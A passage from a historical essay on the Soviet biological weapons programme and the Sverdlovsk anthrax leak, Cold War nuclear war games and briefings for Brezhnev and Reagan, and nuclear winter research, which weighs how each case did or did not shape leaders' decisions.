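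One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had ended its own programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. All the Soviet weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the American programme continued. These briefings are good evidence of what the government told its scientists, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, since the United States destroyed its stocks in front of foreign journalists. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength to help generals get money.

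The official Soviet story was that the Americans had closed their army laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. The United States could not disprove this by burning its anthrax stockpile, because a suspicious rival would still wonder about undisclosed facilities. Nixon had also openly kept defensive research.

American deception may have encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its biological programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to pass on the claim that a secret offensive programme still existed. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov’s Run*, asked whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever", and the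 timing fits well. Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, that it did not affect the decision. He adds that the Central Committee papers he has seen never mention it. His conclusion is probably the best available, but it is not secure, because those papers begin in 1986, some fifteen years too late to settle the question, and the informants he lists do not include the intelligence officers who would have received the messages.

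The case for Ovchinnikov's influence is stronger. Former weapons scientists agree almost unanimously that he mattered most. Under a second order in 1974, the government also spent heavily on civilian biotechnology, as he had reportedly wanted. But part of the story is hearsay. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director, described a memorandum that Ovchinnikov sent to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, but he had never read it. Friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him what was in it.

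Secrecy is the best documented of the four explanations. The programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about military strategy, and the two volumes they produced do not contain the words "biology" or "biological". We can only guess whether more critics would have changed the outcome, but the doubters in the ministry could make their case to very few people, and they had to argue against intelligence reports they could not check.

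There was also a military case for the programme, and the American renunciation may have strengthened it. Zilinskas reasons that the General Staff saw an advantage in having weapons that its enemies did not know about and had not prepared for. In the sum, B rises when the other side gives up a weapon and relaxes its defences, while S, the harm from imitation and lost support, falls close to zero as long as nobody finds out. But a hidden weapon cannot deter anyone. Soviet planners seem to have considered blowback only when choosing which disease to use. Many of the scientists thought China was the likely target, and Zilinskas points out that a contagious disease would have been a poor choice against a country that shared a 4,300-kilometre border with the Soviet Union.

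Meselson had reached Nixon through Kissinger, but the scientist with that kind of access in Moscow, Ovchinnikov, was promoting biological weapons. American ideas about nuclear arms control had spread to the Soviet Union, but foreign biologists could not argue against a biological programme that their Soviet colleagues either did not know about or had to deny.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. People who had worked in the programme said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*).

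At least 66 people died in the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) tabulated 66 deaths and 11 survivors in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, working from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government later used to compensate families. Witnesses cited in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* put the toll at about 105. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the exact number may never be known.

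Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Posters warned people against it, and officials seized and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. When Western newspapers reported the deaths in early 1980, the state news agency TASS replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

American intelligence soon concluded that an accident at a weapons plant had caused the outbreak. The CIA asked Meselson to look at the evidence, and he was not convinced. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson was also helping to show that another American accusation, about toxins in South-East Asia, lacked good evidence. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their version in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to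 eating infected meat. Meselson called this "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it, although he still wanted an investigation in Sverdlovsk.

Meselson was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and he returned the next year. His team interviewed families and survivors, read gravestones and mapped where each victim had been in the first week of April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. One of Meselson's co-authors, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated the victims in 1979 and was among the Soviet doctors who had met him in Moscow in the 1980s. Meselson's published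 findings showed that the Americans had been right about the source. He still thought the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, which American specialists found absurd.

The accident was a clear case of blowback, since the weapon had killed Soviet citizens in peacetime, but the programme continued. Boris Yeltsin, then the region's party chief, later recalled that he went to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and that Andropov telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin believed this had happened, but the military moved the work elsewhere and built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet leadership had also responded to an earlier accident by moving the work. In 1937 a scientist from the germ warfare institute unknowingly carried plague to Moscow and died along with two people he had infected, and the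 leadership had the institute moved to an island.

Both times the leaders learned that the work was dangerous near a city, and moved it. They had no reason to learn more, because an accident in a factory is little evidence of what the weapon would do to a distant enemy, and moving the factory lowers H again. The leaders also lost no support over the deaths. The dead sheep in Utah had done the US Army more political damage. In Sverdlovsk the families believed, or had to pretend to believe, that the meat was to blame.

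### Defectors and denials

Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described how big the programme was. Kremlin papers published by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that Sverdlovsk was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording he objected to.

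On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a letter with a very selective history of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President George H. W. Bush, British leaders or their senior officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme. These foreign messengers were very senior and well informed, but they reached only Gorbachev, not the officers and officials who controlled the laboratories and routinely lied to him.

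How much Gorbachev knew is disputed. Hoffman finds his role before Zaikov's letter unclear, but Leitenberg is certain from Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew the programme existed when he denied it to Bush. Gorbachev was losing control of the country at the time and had turned to hardliners for support. Since November 1986 officials had been discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. A foreign observer who saw only the destruction would have been misled, because the plants could have replaced the stockpiles.

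Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. He later recalled saying, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." In April he issued a decree promising that Russia would keep to the convention, and on 27 May he admitted the deception publicly. Later that year Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States and confirmed that the programme was larger than American intelligence had thought.

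### Russian compliance since 1992

Yeltsin seems to have assumed that a decree would end the programme. He had promised to dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military laboratories to visitors, but Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks, which ended in 1996. Western aid helped convert many Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work, as foreigners could see for themselves, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. After Vladimir Putin took power at the end of 1999, the Russian government withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and it has since maintained that all the Soviet work was defensive.

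In October 2026, after a death at a plague laboratory in Irkutsk, Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* (2026) reported that the United States was still accusing Russia of developing banned biological weapons. A month earlier, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* had linked a closed island facility to an institute already accused of weapons work for the Russian military. Neither report proves that Russia has such weapons. On 23 September the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused several countries of doing suspicious military biological work abroad under peaceful pretexts and called for a mechanism under the convention to check such research, according to *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

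## War games and briefings that showed leaders the result of their own plans, 1972–1984

Few people in Moscow could argue against the germ programme, because hardly anyone knew of it. But in 1972 the Soviet General Staff, which planned operations for all the armed forces, showed the country's leaders what a nuclear war would do to them. American leaders took part in similar briefings and games ten years later. Brezhnev, for one, was visibly frightened, but it is harder to establish whether fear changed anybody's plans.

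### Brezhnev at the button

Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, attended the 1972 exercise with his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and his defence minister, Andrei Grechko. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, helped to run it. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, contains the interviews he gave them between 1990 and 1992.

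The staff used computers to model an American first strike with 70 per cent of the United States' strategic weapons. The models predicted that 80 million Soviet citizens would die, the Soviet Union would lose 85 per cent of its industry, and its armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength. Fallout would make the European part of the country deadly. The Soviet reply would do even more damage to the United States.

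The staff had also scheduled launches of three real missiles with dummy warheads, and gave Brezhnev a button to press. Danilevich, standing two places away, saw that Brezhnev was pale and his hand trembled. Brezhnev asked Grechko several times whether pressing it would have any real effect: "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?"

Danilevich had written the summary of the study behind the exercise. The General Staff never published the summary because officers thought it would damage morale and resolve, and it "buried" the other results too. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin had raised the same objection in 1965.

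In later studies, analysts added coefficients that reduced the destruction their models predicted. They assumed that some warheads would fail to explode, that others would miss, and that fewer would burst at ground level, where an explosion produces the most fallout. Such corrections compound, so if a fifth of the warheads fail and a fifth of the rest miss, 36 per cent fewer hit their targets. Danilevich said that analysts made these corrections to soften the picture for decision-makers, although such corrections can be honest, since real weapons do fail. He thought the softer picture made leaders somewhat more willing to fight a nuclear war, and that this lasted until the early or mid-1980s.

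The exercise had a second unwelcome effect. Its figures covered only R, the harm from the enemy's weapons, and a planner who fears those weapons can try to avoid war or destroy them first. Danilevich said that after 1972 the staff planned a first strike with as many weapons as possible, because whoever struck first would win, but he also insisted elsewhere in the interviews that the General Staff never seriously considered starting a nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) takes a distinction from the Pentagon study that may reconcile the two statements. Soviet planners wanted to be able to hit an enemy who was already preparing to fire, and this remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

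Soviet political leaders never took part in such an exercise again. The arsenal kept growing, and Danilevich said nobody who decided on new missiles in the mid-1970s considered the consequences of using them. Hines and colleagues blamed the weapons industry, which they thought had more influence than the generals. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored their study, doubted this, and Danilevich said the General Staff had the final say.

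The story of the button depends on Danilevich's memory after twenty years, and his low opinion of Brezhnev as a military decision-maker may have influenced his account. The casualty figures are more reliable, since he had worked on them himself and they fit other Soviet studies. Burr and Savranskaya cite a 1968 Defence Ministry study that found the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

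### Planning for a war without nuclear weapons

Over the next decade the General Staff came to expect that a war in Europe would stay non-nuclear for longer, as Danilevich's dates show.

| Period | Expected length of the non-nuclear phase |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Hours or days |
| 1977 | Five or six days |
| 1979 | The whole first operation, as far as France |
| 1980–81 | Possibly the entire war |

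By 1981, nine years after the exercise, the staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and "operationally counter-productive". Danilevich gave reasons other than the exercise for this. Soviet officers had watched NATO's exercises and seen the alliance put off nuclear use for longer and longer. The people in charge had also changed. Grechko had stood beside Brezhnev in 1972, yet as long as he was minister he insisted that the Soviet Union would answer even one nuclear explosion with its whole arsenal. After he left office in 1976, the staff began to plan for smaller replies under his successor.

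Soviet planners were also learning what their own weapons would do to them. In the 1960s they planned for about 80 per cent of their strikes to burst at ground level, and had not studied whether the fallout would reach the Soviet Union. Later models of a war in Central Europe, described by Burr and Savranskaya, predicted that if Soviet forces hit every NATO airfield with nuclear weapons, the fallout would reach the Soviet Union's allies and some of its own territory. If the two sides used a fifth of the nuclear weapons in the region, armies could no longer operate there.

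This was evidence of blowback (H). Danilevich said that before the 1960s, officers thought the Soviet Union would survive an equal exchange because of its size and scattered population. By the 1970s they saw no chance of surviving one, and by the 1980s they had concluded that "we would be destroyed by our own strike". They also made this point to Fidel Castro when he urged Moscow to take a harder line. Striking first would not prevent that kind of harm, and the staff dropped the pre-emptive strike from its exercises around 1980.

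When an interviewer asked how the General Staff had realised that nuclear weapons had no military use, Danilevich answered that it never had. The staff had decided only that large-scale use was senseless. It still wanted the weapons as a deterrent, and it looked for ways to fire a few of them without destroying everything.

Preparing for a long conventional war created an arms race of its own. The staff expected to lose about 20,000 tanks a year, while factories made 10,000 to 12,000. Factories could not easily increase production in wartime, because a modern tank needed parts from 340 plants, compared with four for the T-34 of the Second World War. The army therefore kept its old tanks as a reserve and continued to build new ones. Western planners, who did not know the reason, saw a growing tank army facing Germany.

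### Reagan is briefed on the war plan

President Ronald Reagan received his first full briefing on the American plan for nuclear war on 26 February 1982, thirteen months after taking office. *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, includes a detailed outline of the briefing. Officers were to tell Reagan that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence. He would have about 25 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory, but only a few minutes for those from submarines. American weapons would strike Soviet nuclear forces, other military forces, industry and the political leadership.

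The outline listed choices that Reagan did not have, such as sparing certain cities. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, later explained that the target planners had defined "city" in such a way that an attack sparing those cities would still have obliterated all of them. The outline gives the numbers of dead but no other effects of nuclear explosions, and American planners usually counted damage from blast but not from fire. If the officers followed the outline, Reagan learned that the war would be terrible but not how little control he would have over it.

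The briefing prepared him for Ivy League, an exercise held from 1 to 5 March. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice-president. In a version that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, Soviet forces used chemical weapons against American troops and a nuclear weapon against an American ship. Rogers replied to the chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day a Soviet strike of 5,000 megatons killed him, and Helms ordered retaliation from an airborne command post.

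Reagan attended briefly on the first day. Thomas Reed, the aide who had arranged his briefing, remembered that much of the map of the United States "turned into a sea of red". In his diary that day, Reagan mentioned only working on speeches. Reed thought Reagan had absorbed the briefings well, but no record shows what Reagan concluded from them. He had already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years before he saw the plan.

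The Pentagon ran the exercise to find out whether orders, communications and the presidential succession would work, so it was a poor way to change anyone's mind about the plan. One CIA participant complained that shortly after the missiles had landed, with enemy bombers three hours away, people in the command post were mainly discussing how to reconstitute Congress. On 20 May Reagan signed a directive ordering the forces to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict".

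### Proud Prophet, June 1983

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run war games at the RAND Corporation, wanted top officials to play out a crisis themselves. He had proposed such a game during John F. Kennedy's presidency, but Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling took the idea to Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, and General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The game would test the existing war plans, especially those for defending Western Europe, with the people who would have to carry them out as players.

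Weinberger agreed on condition that the other players did not know he was taking part. He feared they would behave differently if they knew, or that the press would find out and alarm the Soviet government. Phillip Karber, the director of Weinberger's small strategy group, sat in his place and relayed his decisions. A retired air force general, Ray Sitton, did the same for General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones.

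Preparations took a year and a half and included a trial run and a separate game on industrial mobilisation. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part. The American side used NATO's strategy of flexible response and a modified but realistic version of the nuclear war plan. Officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, following Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Schelling led the umpires. According to War Room, the fighting began on 13 June and went on round the clock for 12 days, which would mean it ended on 24 June, but the same account spreads those days over seven weeks.

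The Soviet side opened with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to find out who was responsible, then deployed its forces defensively along the border. Soviet and allied armies attacked, and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases to reduce air attacks on their tanks. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side responded with similar weapons to stop reinforcements from arriving.

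At this point the front stabilised, as NATO had hoped it would after a few nuclear explosions. But both sides continued with larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, and explained their actions over a hotline that neither trusted. Then they fired strategic weapons at military targets, including a Soviet naval base at Baltiysk, and damaged nearby cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, and the war had spread to Hawaii, Alaska and America's allies in Asia. Weinberger then ordered a general nuclear response, the last step in NATO's strategy.

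Paul Bracken, a political scientist who kept a record of the game, put the deaths in the first exchanges at half a billion. He thought at least as many more would have died of radiation and starvation. Weinberger and Vessey had followed the approved strategy through all three stages.

### Whether the game changed policy

Bracken wrote that Weinberger and Vessey found many of the ideas they had tested irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and rejected them at once. War Room lists three that the Pentagon would no longer rely on: launching missiles on warning of an attack, using nuclear weapons early, and expecting a limited strike to bring the Soviet leadership to a ceasefire. The later history of these ideas is more complicated than this account suggests.

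| Idea reportedly dropped | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Launching on warning | Reagan gained a real option to launch under attack later in the 1980s |
| Limited strikes to end a war | Planners made small attack options available in the late 1980s, after Weinberger insisted |
| Early nuclear use in Europe | The US Army kept its nuclear artillery until the withdrawals of 1991 |

The first two entries come from the National Security Archive's account of the war plan, and they don't rule out that the game had an effect. Military planners had previously treated launching on warning as their own decision, and a formal option gave the president at least some say. Weinberger, having just ordered all-out nuclear war in the game because he had no smaller option, might also have wanted smaller options. But that would mean he had learned to make nuclear strikes easier to limit, which is nearly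 the opposite of the lesson Bracken's readers usually take from the game.

Reagan's public language changed the year before the game, so it is not evidence that the game had an effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008) traces the change to a public outcry over officials who talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. Reagan said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". General Jones told a newspaper that year that he saw little chance of keeping a nuclear war limited. In late summer Weinberger wrote to 70 newspapers and magazines to deny that the government was planning for a long nuclear war.

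The secret guidance that Weinberger signed in March 1982 planned for a nuclear war. It required American forces to keep nuclear weapons in reserve under all circumstances, so that the country would never end a war without them while its enemies still had some. Weinberger argued that this would deter an attack and did not mean that anyone expected to win. None of the accounts of Proud Prophet mentions an order withdrawing the guidance after the game.

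The best evidence on Proud Prophet would be the official after-action report, but the government has blacked out its findings. According to one released sentence, signals that seem clear to one side are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". Nearly everything else comes from Bracken and Karber, who both worked on the game, and from the journalist William Langewiesche. It is not known whether Weinberger told Reagan the result. The game probably frightened the few people who knew how it ended, but the claim that it changed American policy rests on the word of people who helped run it.

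### Able Archer and *The Day After*

For Reagan himself, the documents point to two other events of 1983. From 7 to 11 November, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Larger manoeuvres that autumn had included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During Able Archer, some crews moved aircraft carrying realistic dummy warheads out of their hangars. The National Security Archive also reports "slips of the tongue" in which officers called bomber flights "strikes".

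The Soviet air force stopped all its flights in the region except intelligence flights, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, saw signs of an alert and decided not to raise the readiness of Western forces in response.

Analysts have argued ever since over how frightened the Soviet leaders were. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that they did not see a genuine danger of war. In 1990 a board of presidential advisers with access to the secret files rejected that estimate as overconfident, and wrote that the exercise might have put relations "on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) calls the board's report the strongest evidence that the danger was real. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983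 but denied that the General Staff had expected an attack, and suggested that the KGB had exaggerated. He was describing his colleagues' beliefs, whereas the board relied on what Soviet forces did, and worried commanders may have taken precautions against an attack that the planners in Moscow thought unlikely.

On 18 November, a week after the Able Archer exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them. He probably did not have the exercise in mind, since his daily intelligence briefings had not mentioned it while it was going on. There is better evidence of his reaction from June 1984, when he read a CIA memorandum on Soviet preparations during the scare and called the events "really scary". He had learned that the other side might attack out of fear, which is a reason to reassure an enemy but not evidence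 that a weapon harms its owner.

On 10 October 1983, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, at Camp David, about six weeks before its broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", which is a clearer record of his feelings than anything that survives from the war-plan briefing. In the same entry he wrote that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, so he had not concluded that the weapons were useless.

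### What a game can show

Fred Iklé, the Pentagon official who supervised the 1982 guidance, once remarked that nobody talking about nuclear war knew what he was talking about, because "we have no empirical feedback". A game cannot supply that feedback, because its players decide how the enemy behaves. In Proud Prophet, the American experts playing the Soviet side relied on their own understanding of Soviet plans when they decided that it would keep fighting after a limited strike.

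Danilevich's interviews are a rare check on that decision. The General Staff had once promised a full-scale reply to any nuclear attack, but by the early 1980s its exercises included proportionate replies. If NATO fired 20 weapons at Soviet forces, the Soviets might fire 15 back. The American players may therefore have made their opponents too inflexible. But Danilevich also thought that even a limited strike would quickly have led to a global war, and that real events would not follow any of a thousand scenarios. His account therefore supports the game's ending better than the steps leading to it.

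Repeating a war game adds less evidence than one might expect. War Room mentions games in 2004 and 2018 that ended much like Proud Prophet. If such a war would run out of control only half the time, three independent games would still all end in disaster one time in eight. These three were hardly independent, since American experts designed them with many of the same ideas about how wars escalate.

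But a game can reveal faults on the players' own side. Proud Prophet showed that two officials who did not want a nuclear war could still end up in one by following their instructions, and that messages they thought were clear were not understood. Neither finding depends on an accurate picture of the Soviet Union. Schelling's game also ran until the players had exhausted the plan, unlike the Vietnam games that the JASON scientists had criticised for stopping too early.

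People remember a decision they had to make better than a figure they read, which is why organisers of crisis exercises about AI also want senior officials to play. But the effect is limited to those who play. Weinberger and Vessey gave the orders in Proud Prophet, but the president, the only person who could have given them in a real war, did not take part. Danilevich had heard of an American game in which former defence secretaries made the decisions. He thought that if someone had forced the Soviet leaders of the time to play one side of it, "it would probably have been a big step forward".

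## Nuclear winter: what the research found, 1982–2026

The briefings and war games of the early 1980s covered blast, radiation and fallout, but not the smoke from burning cities. Scientists first studied that smoke in 1982, and soon concluded that it could darken and chill much of the world for months or years, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they are right, a large nuclear attack would be self-defeating even if the victim never fired back, because the cold would reach the attacker's own farms.

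### From burning cities to failed harvests

Heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires as it breaks up buildings. With enough fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives it upwards in a single column. Conventional bombs caused a firestorm at Hamburg in 1943, and its plume rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. The atomic bomb caused another at Hiroshima. The area burned at Nagasaki was only about a quarter as large, possibly because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

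The smoke contains soot, fine particles of black carbon that strongly absorb sunlight. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, explains why smoke lasts longer if it rises higher. Rain removes most smoke from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within about a week. The stratosphere above is dry and its air mixes very little vertically, so particles can stay there for years.

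Soot that a fire lifts only as far as the upper troposphere can still reach the stratosphere. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the warm air carries the soot higher. Satellites recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March.

Winds then spread the soot around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates from a cooler surface, which reduces rainfall. Crops have to grow in a shorter, colder, drier and darker season. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that a cooling of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. A cooling of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize production in the United States, even if farmers still had all their fuel and machinery.

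### How much sunlight the soot would stop

A simple formula gives the share of sunlight that gets through a layer of soot:

I = I₀ · exp(−τ)

I₀ is the sunlight arriving above the soot, and I is the sunlight reaching the ground. The exponent τ, the optical depth, is the mass of soot over each square metre multiplied by the absorption per gram. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, used an absorption of 6.21 square metres per gram.

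For a war between the United States and Russia, researchers often assume 150 million tonnes of soot. Spread evenly over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that comes to about 0.29 grams per square metre. Multiplying by 6.21 gives a τ of about 1.8, and exp(−1.8) is about 0.16, so roughly a sixth of the sunlight would get through. The same calculation for smaller amounts gives:

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Grams per square metre | τ | Sunlight stopped |
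|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 46% |
| 150 | 0.29 | 1.83 | 84% |

The exact absorption makes little difference. At 5.5 square metres per gram, the largest amount of soot would block four-fifths of the sunlight, and the smallest would block 5 per cent instead of 6. The first 50 million tonnes of soot block more light than the next 100 million, so a war could do most of the damage without using every weapon.

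The formula assumes that the sun is directly overhead and the soot is evenly spread. It also ignores light that the particles scatter, much of which still reaches the ground. Full climate models account for all three. In one simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, described by the Earth science magazine Eos, sunlight at the surface fell by about 75 per cent, not far from the 84 per cent in the table.

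### The first studies, 1982–1990

Paul Crutzen and John Birks began this research in 1982 with a paper on the atmosphere after a nuclear war. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) credit the paper with the first description of how smoke from the fires would affect the atmosphere, although it did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

Five American scientists did so the next year: Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS. Their work grew partly out of research on the atmosphere of Mars. They modelled several dozen imaginary wars, varying the number of weapons, the targets and the amount of smoke.

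"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) took as its main case a war in which 10,400 explosions released 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it over cities and industry. It assumed that fires would burn 12,000 square kilometres of inner city, consuming 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre and turning 1.1 per cent of it into smoke. They would also burn 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, consuming 1.5 grams per square centimetre and turning 3.6 per cent of it into smoke. These figures give about 13 million tonnes of smoke from the inner cities and 124 million from the suburbs. Carl Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at roughly 100 million tonnes.

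In this case, daylight in the Northern Hemisphere fell to a few per cent of normal. Across their cases, the TTAPS scientists projected that land would cool by 10 to 25°C on average, and continental interiors by as much as 30 to 35°C. Daylight fell by a surprisingly similar amount in a much smaller war, in which 1,000 warheads with less than 1 per cent of the explosive yield of the world's nuclear arsenals set fire to the centres of 100 cities.

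The model was crude. It followed particles up and down but not sideways, treated land and ocean separately, and used the year's average sunlight instead of varying it by season. Sagan acknowledged that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent. He also explained that hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had not cooled the planet because they were spread over many years and took place over deserts, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no large fires.

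In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model in which winds carried warmth from the oceans over the land and rain removed more of the smoke. The cooling was much milder than in earlier models, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought the most apocalyptic predictions, such as human extinction, were extremely unlikely, but they still expected serious damage to harvests.

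The TTAPS scientists (Turco, Toon and colleagues) answered their critics in *Climate and Smoke* (1990). They now expected a full-scale war in midsummer to cool northern land at middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C, and by up to 35°C in some places. They had cut their estimates of some fuels, such as timber in buildings, to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. But they had also raised their estimate of the soot from each tonne burned five- or sixfold, and had lowered the share they thought rain would remove at once from 25 to 50 per cent to 10 to 25 per cent.

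These corrections largely cancelled out, which a sceptic could find suspiciously convenient, since the five were reviewing their own theory. The disagreement over "winter" and "autumn" mattered less for food than the words suggest, because by Sagan's figures a cooling in the middle of the revised range would still wipe out American wheat and maize.

### Smaller wars and famine

Interest in the subject faded when the Cold War ended, then revived in 2007 because of the growing arsenals of India and Pakistan. Robock and colleagues considered a war in which each country dropped 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. The 100 bombs had less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive yield of the world's arsenals. An earlier study by Toon and others had estimated that fires from such a war would put 1 to 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere.

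The team placed 5 million tonnes of smoke high in the atmosphere of a modern climate model and ran it three times, for ten simulated years each. The average global surface temperature fell by 1.25°C for several years and was still half a degree below normal after a decade. Rainfall dropped by about a tenth. The three runs gave similar results, so chance weather did not cause the cooling.

This cooling was smaller than in the studies of the 1980s but lasted longer. Older models had stopped too low in the atmosphere to let the soot rise freely. In the new model, the soot rose almost to the top of the stratosphere and took six years to shrink to 37 per cent of its original mass, compared with about one year for particles from a volcanic eruption. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) simulated the same war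 and found that this would take 8.7 years. Hot soot also damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground as the sky cleared.

In the simulation described in Eos, the world was about 10°C colder than normal two or three years after a war between the United States and Russia, with 58 per cent less rain.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined such climate results with models of crops, fishing and trade. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Their India-Pakistan war was larger than the one Robock's team had studied, because both countries had since built more and bigger weapons.

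Most of these people would starve in countries that had taken no part in the war. The estimates depend heavily on what survivors do. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), a review written for a United Nations panel, notes that Xia's team assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt very little. A 2024 study by Rivers and others assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation, such as moving crops to warmer regions and growing seaweed, and found that many or even all famine deaths might be preventable.

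Both assumptions are extreme. Governments restricted rice exports during the price crisis of 2007–08, a far smaller shock, so they probably wouldn't keep trading normally after a nuclear war. But hungry people wouldn't keep planting the same crops in frozen fields either. The crop models also haven't been calibrated for such dim light, and researchers were still running the first growth-chamber experiments in early 2026.

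### The dispute over how much soot would rise

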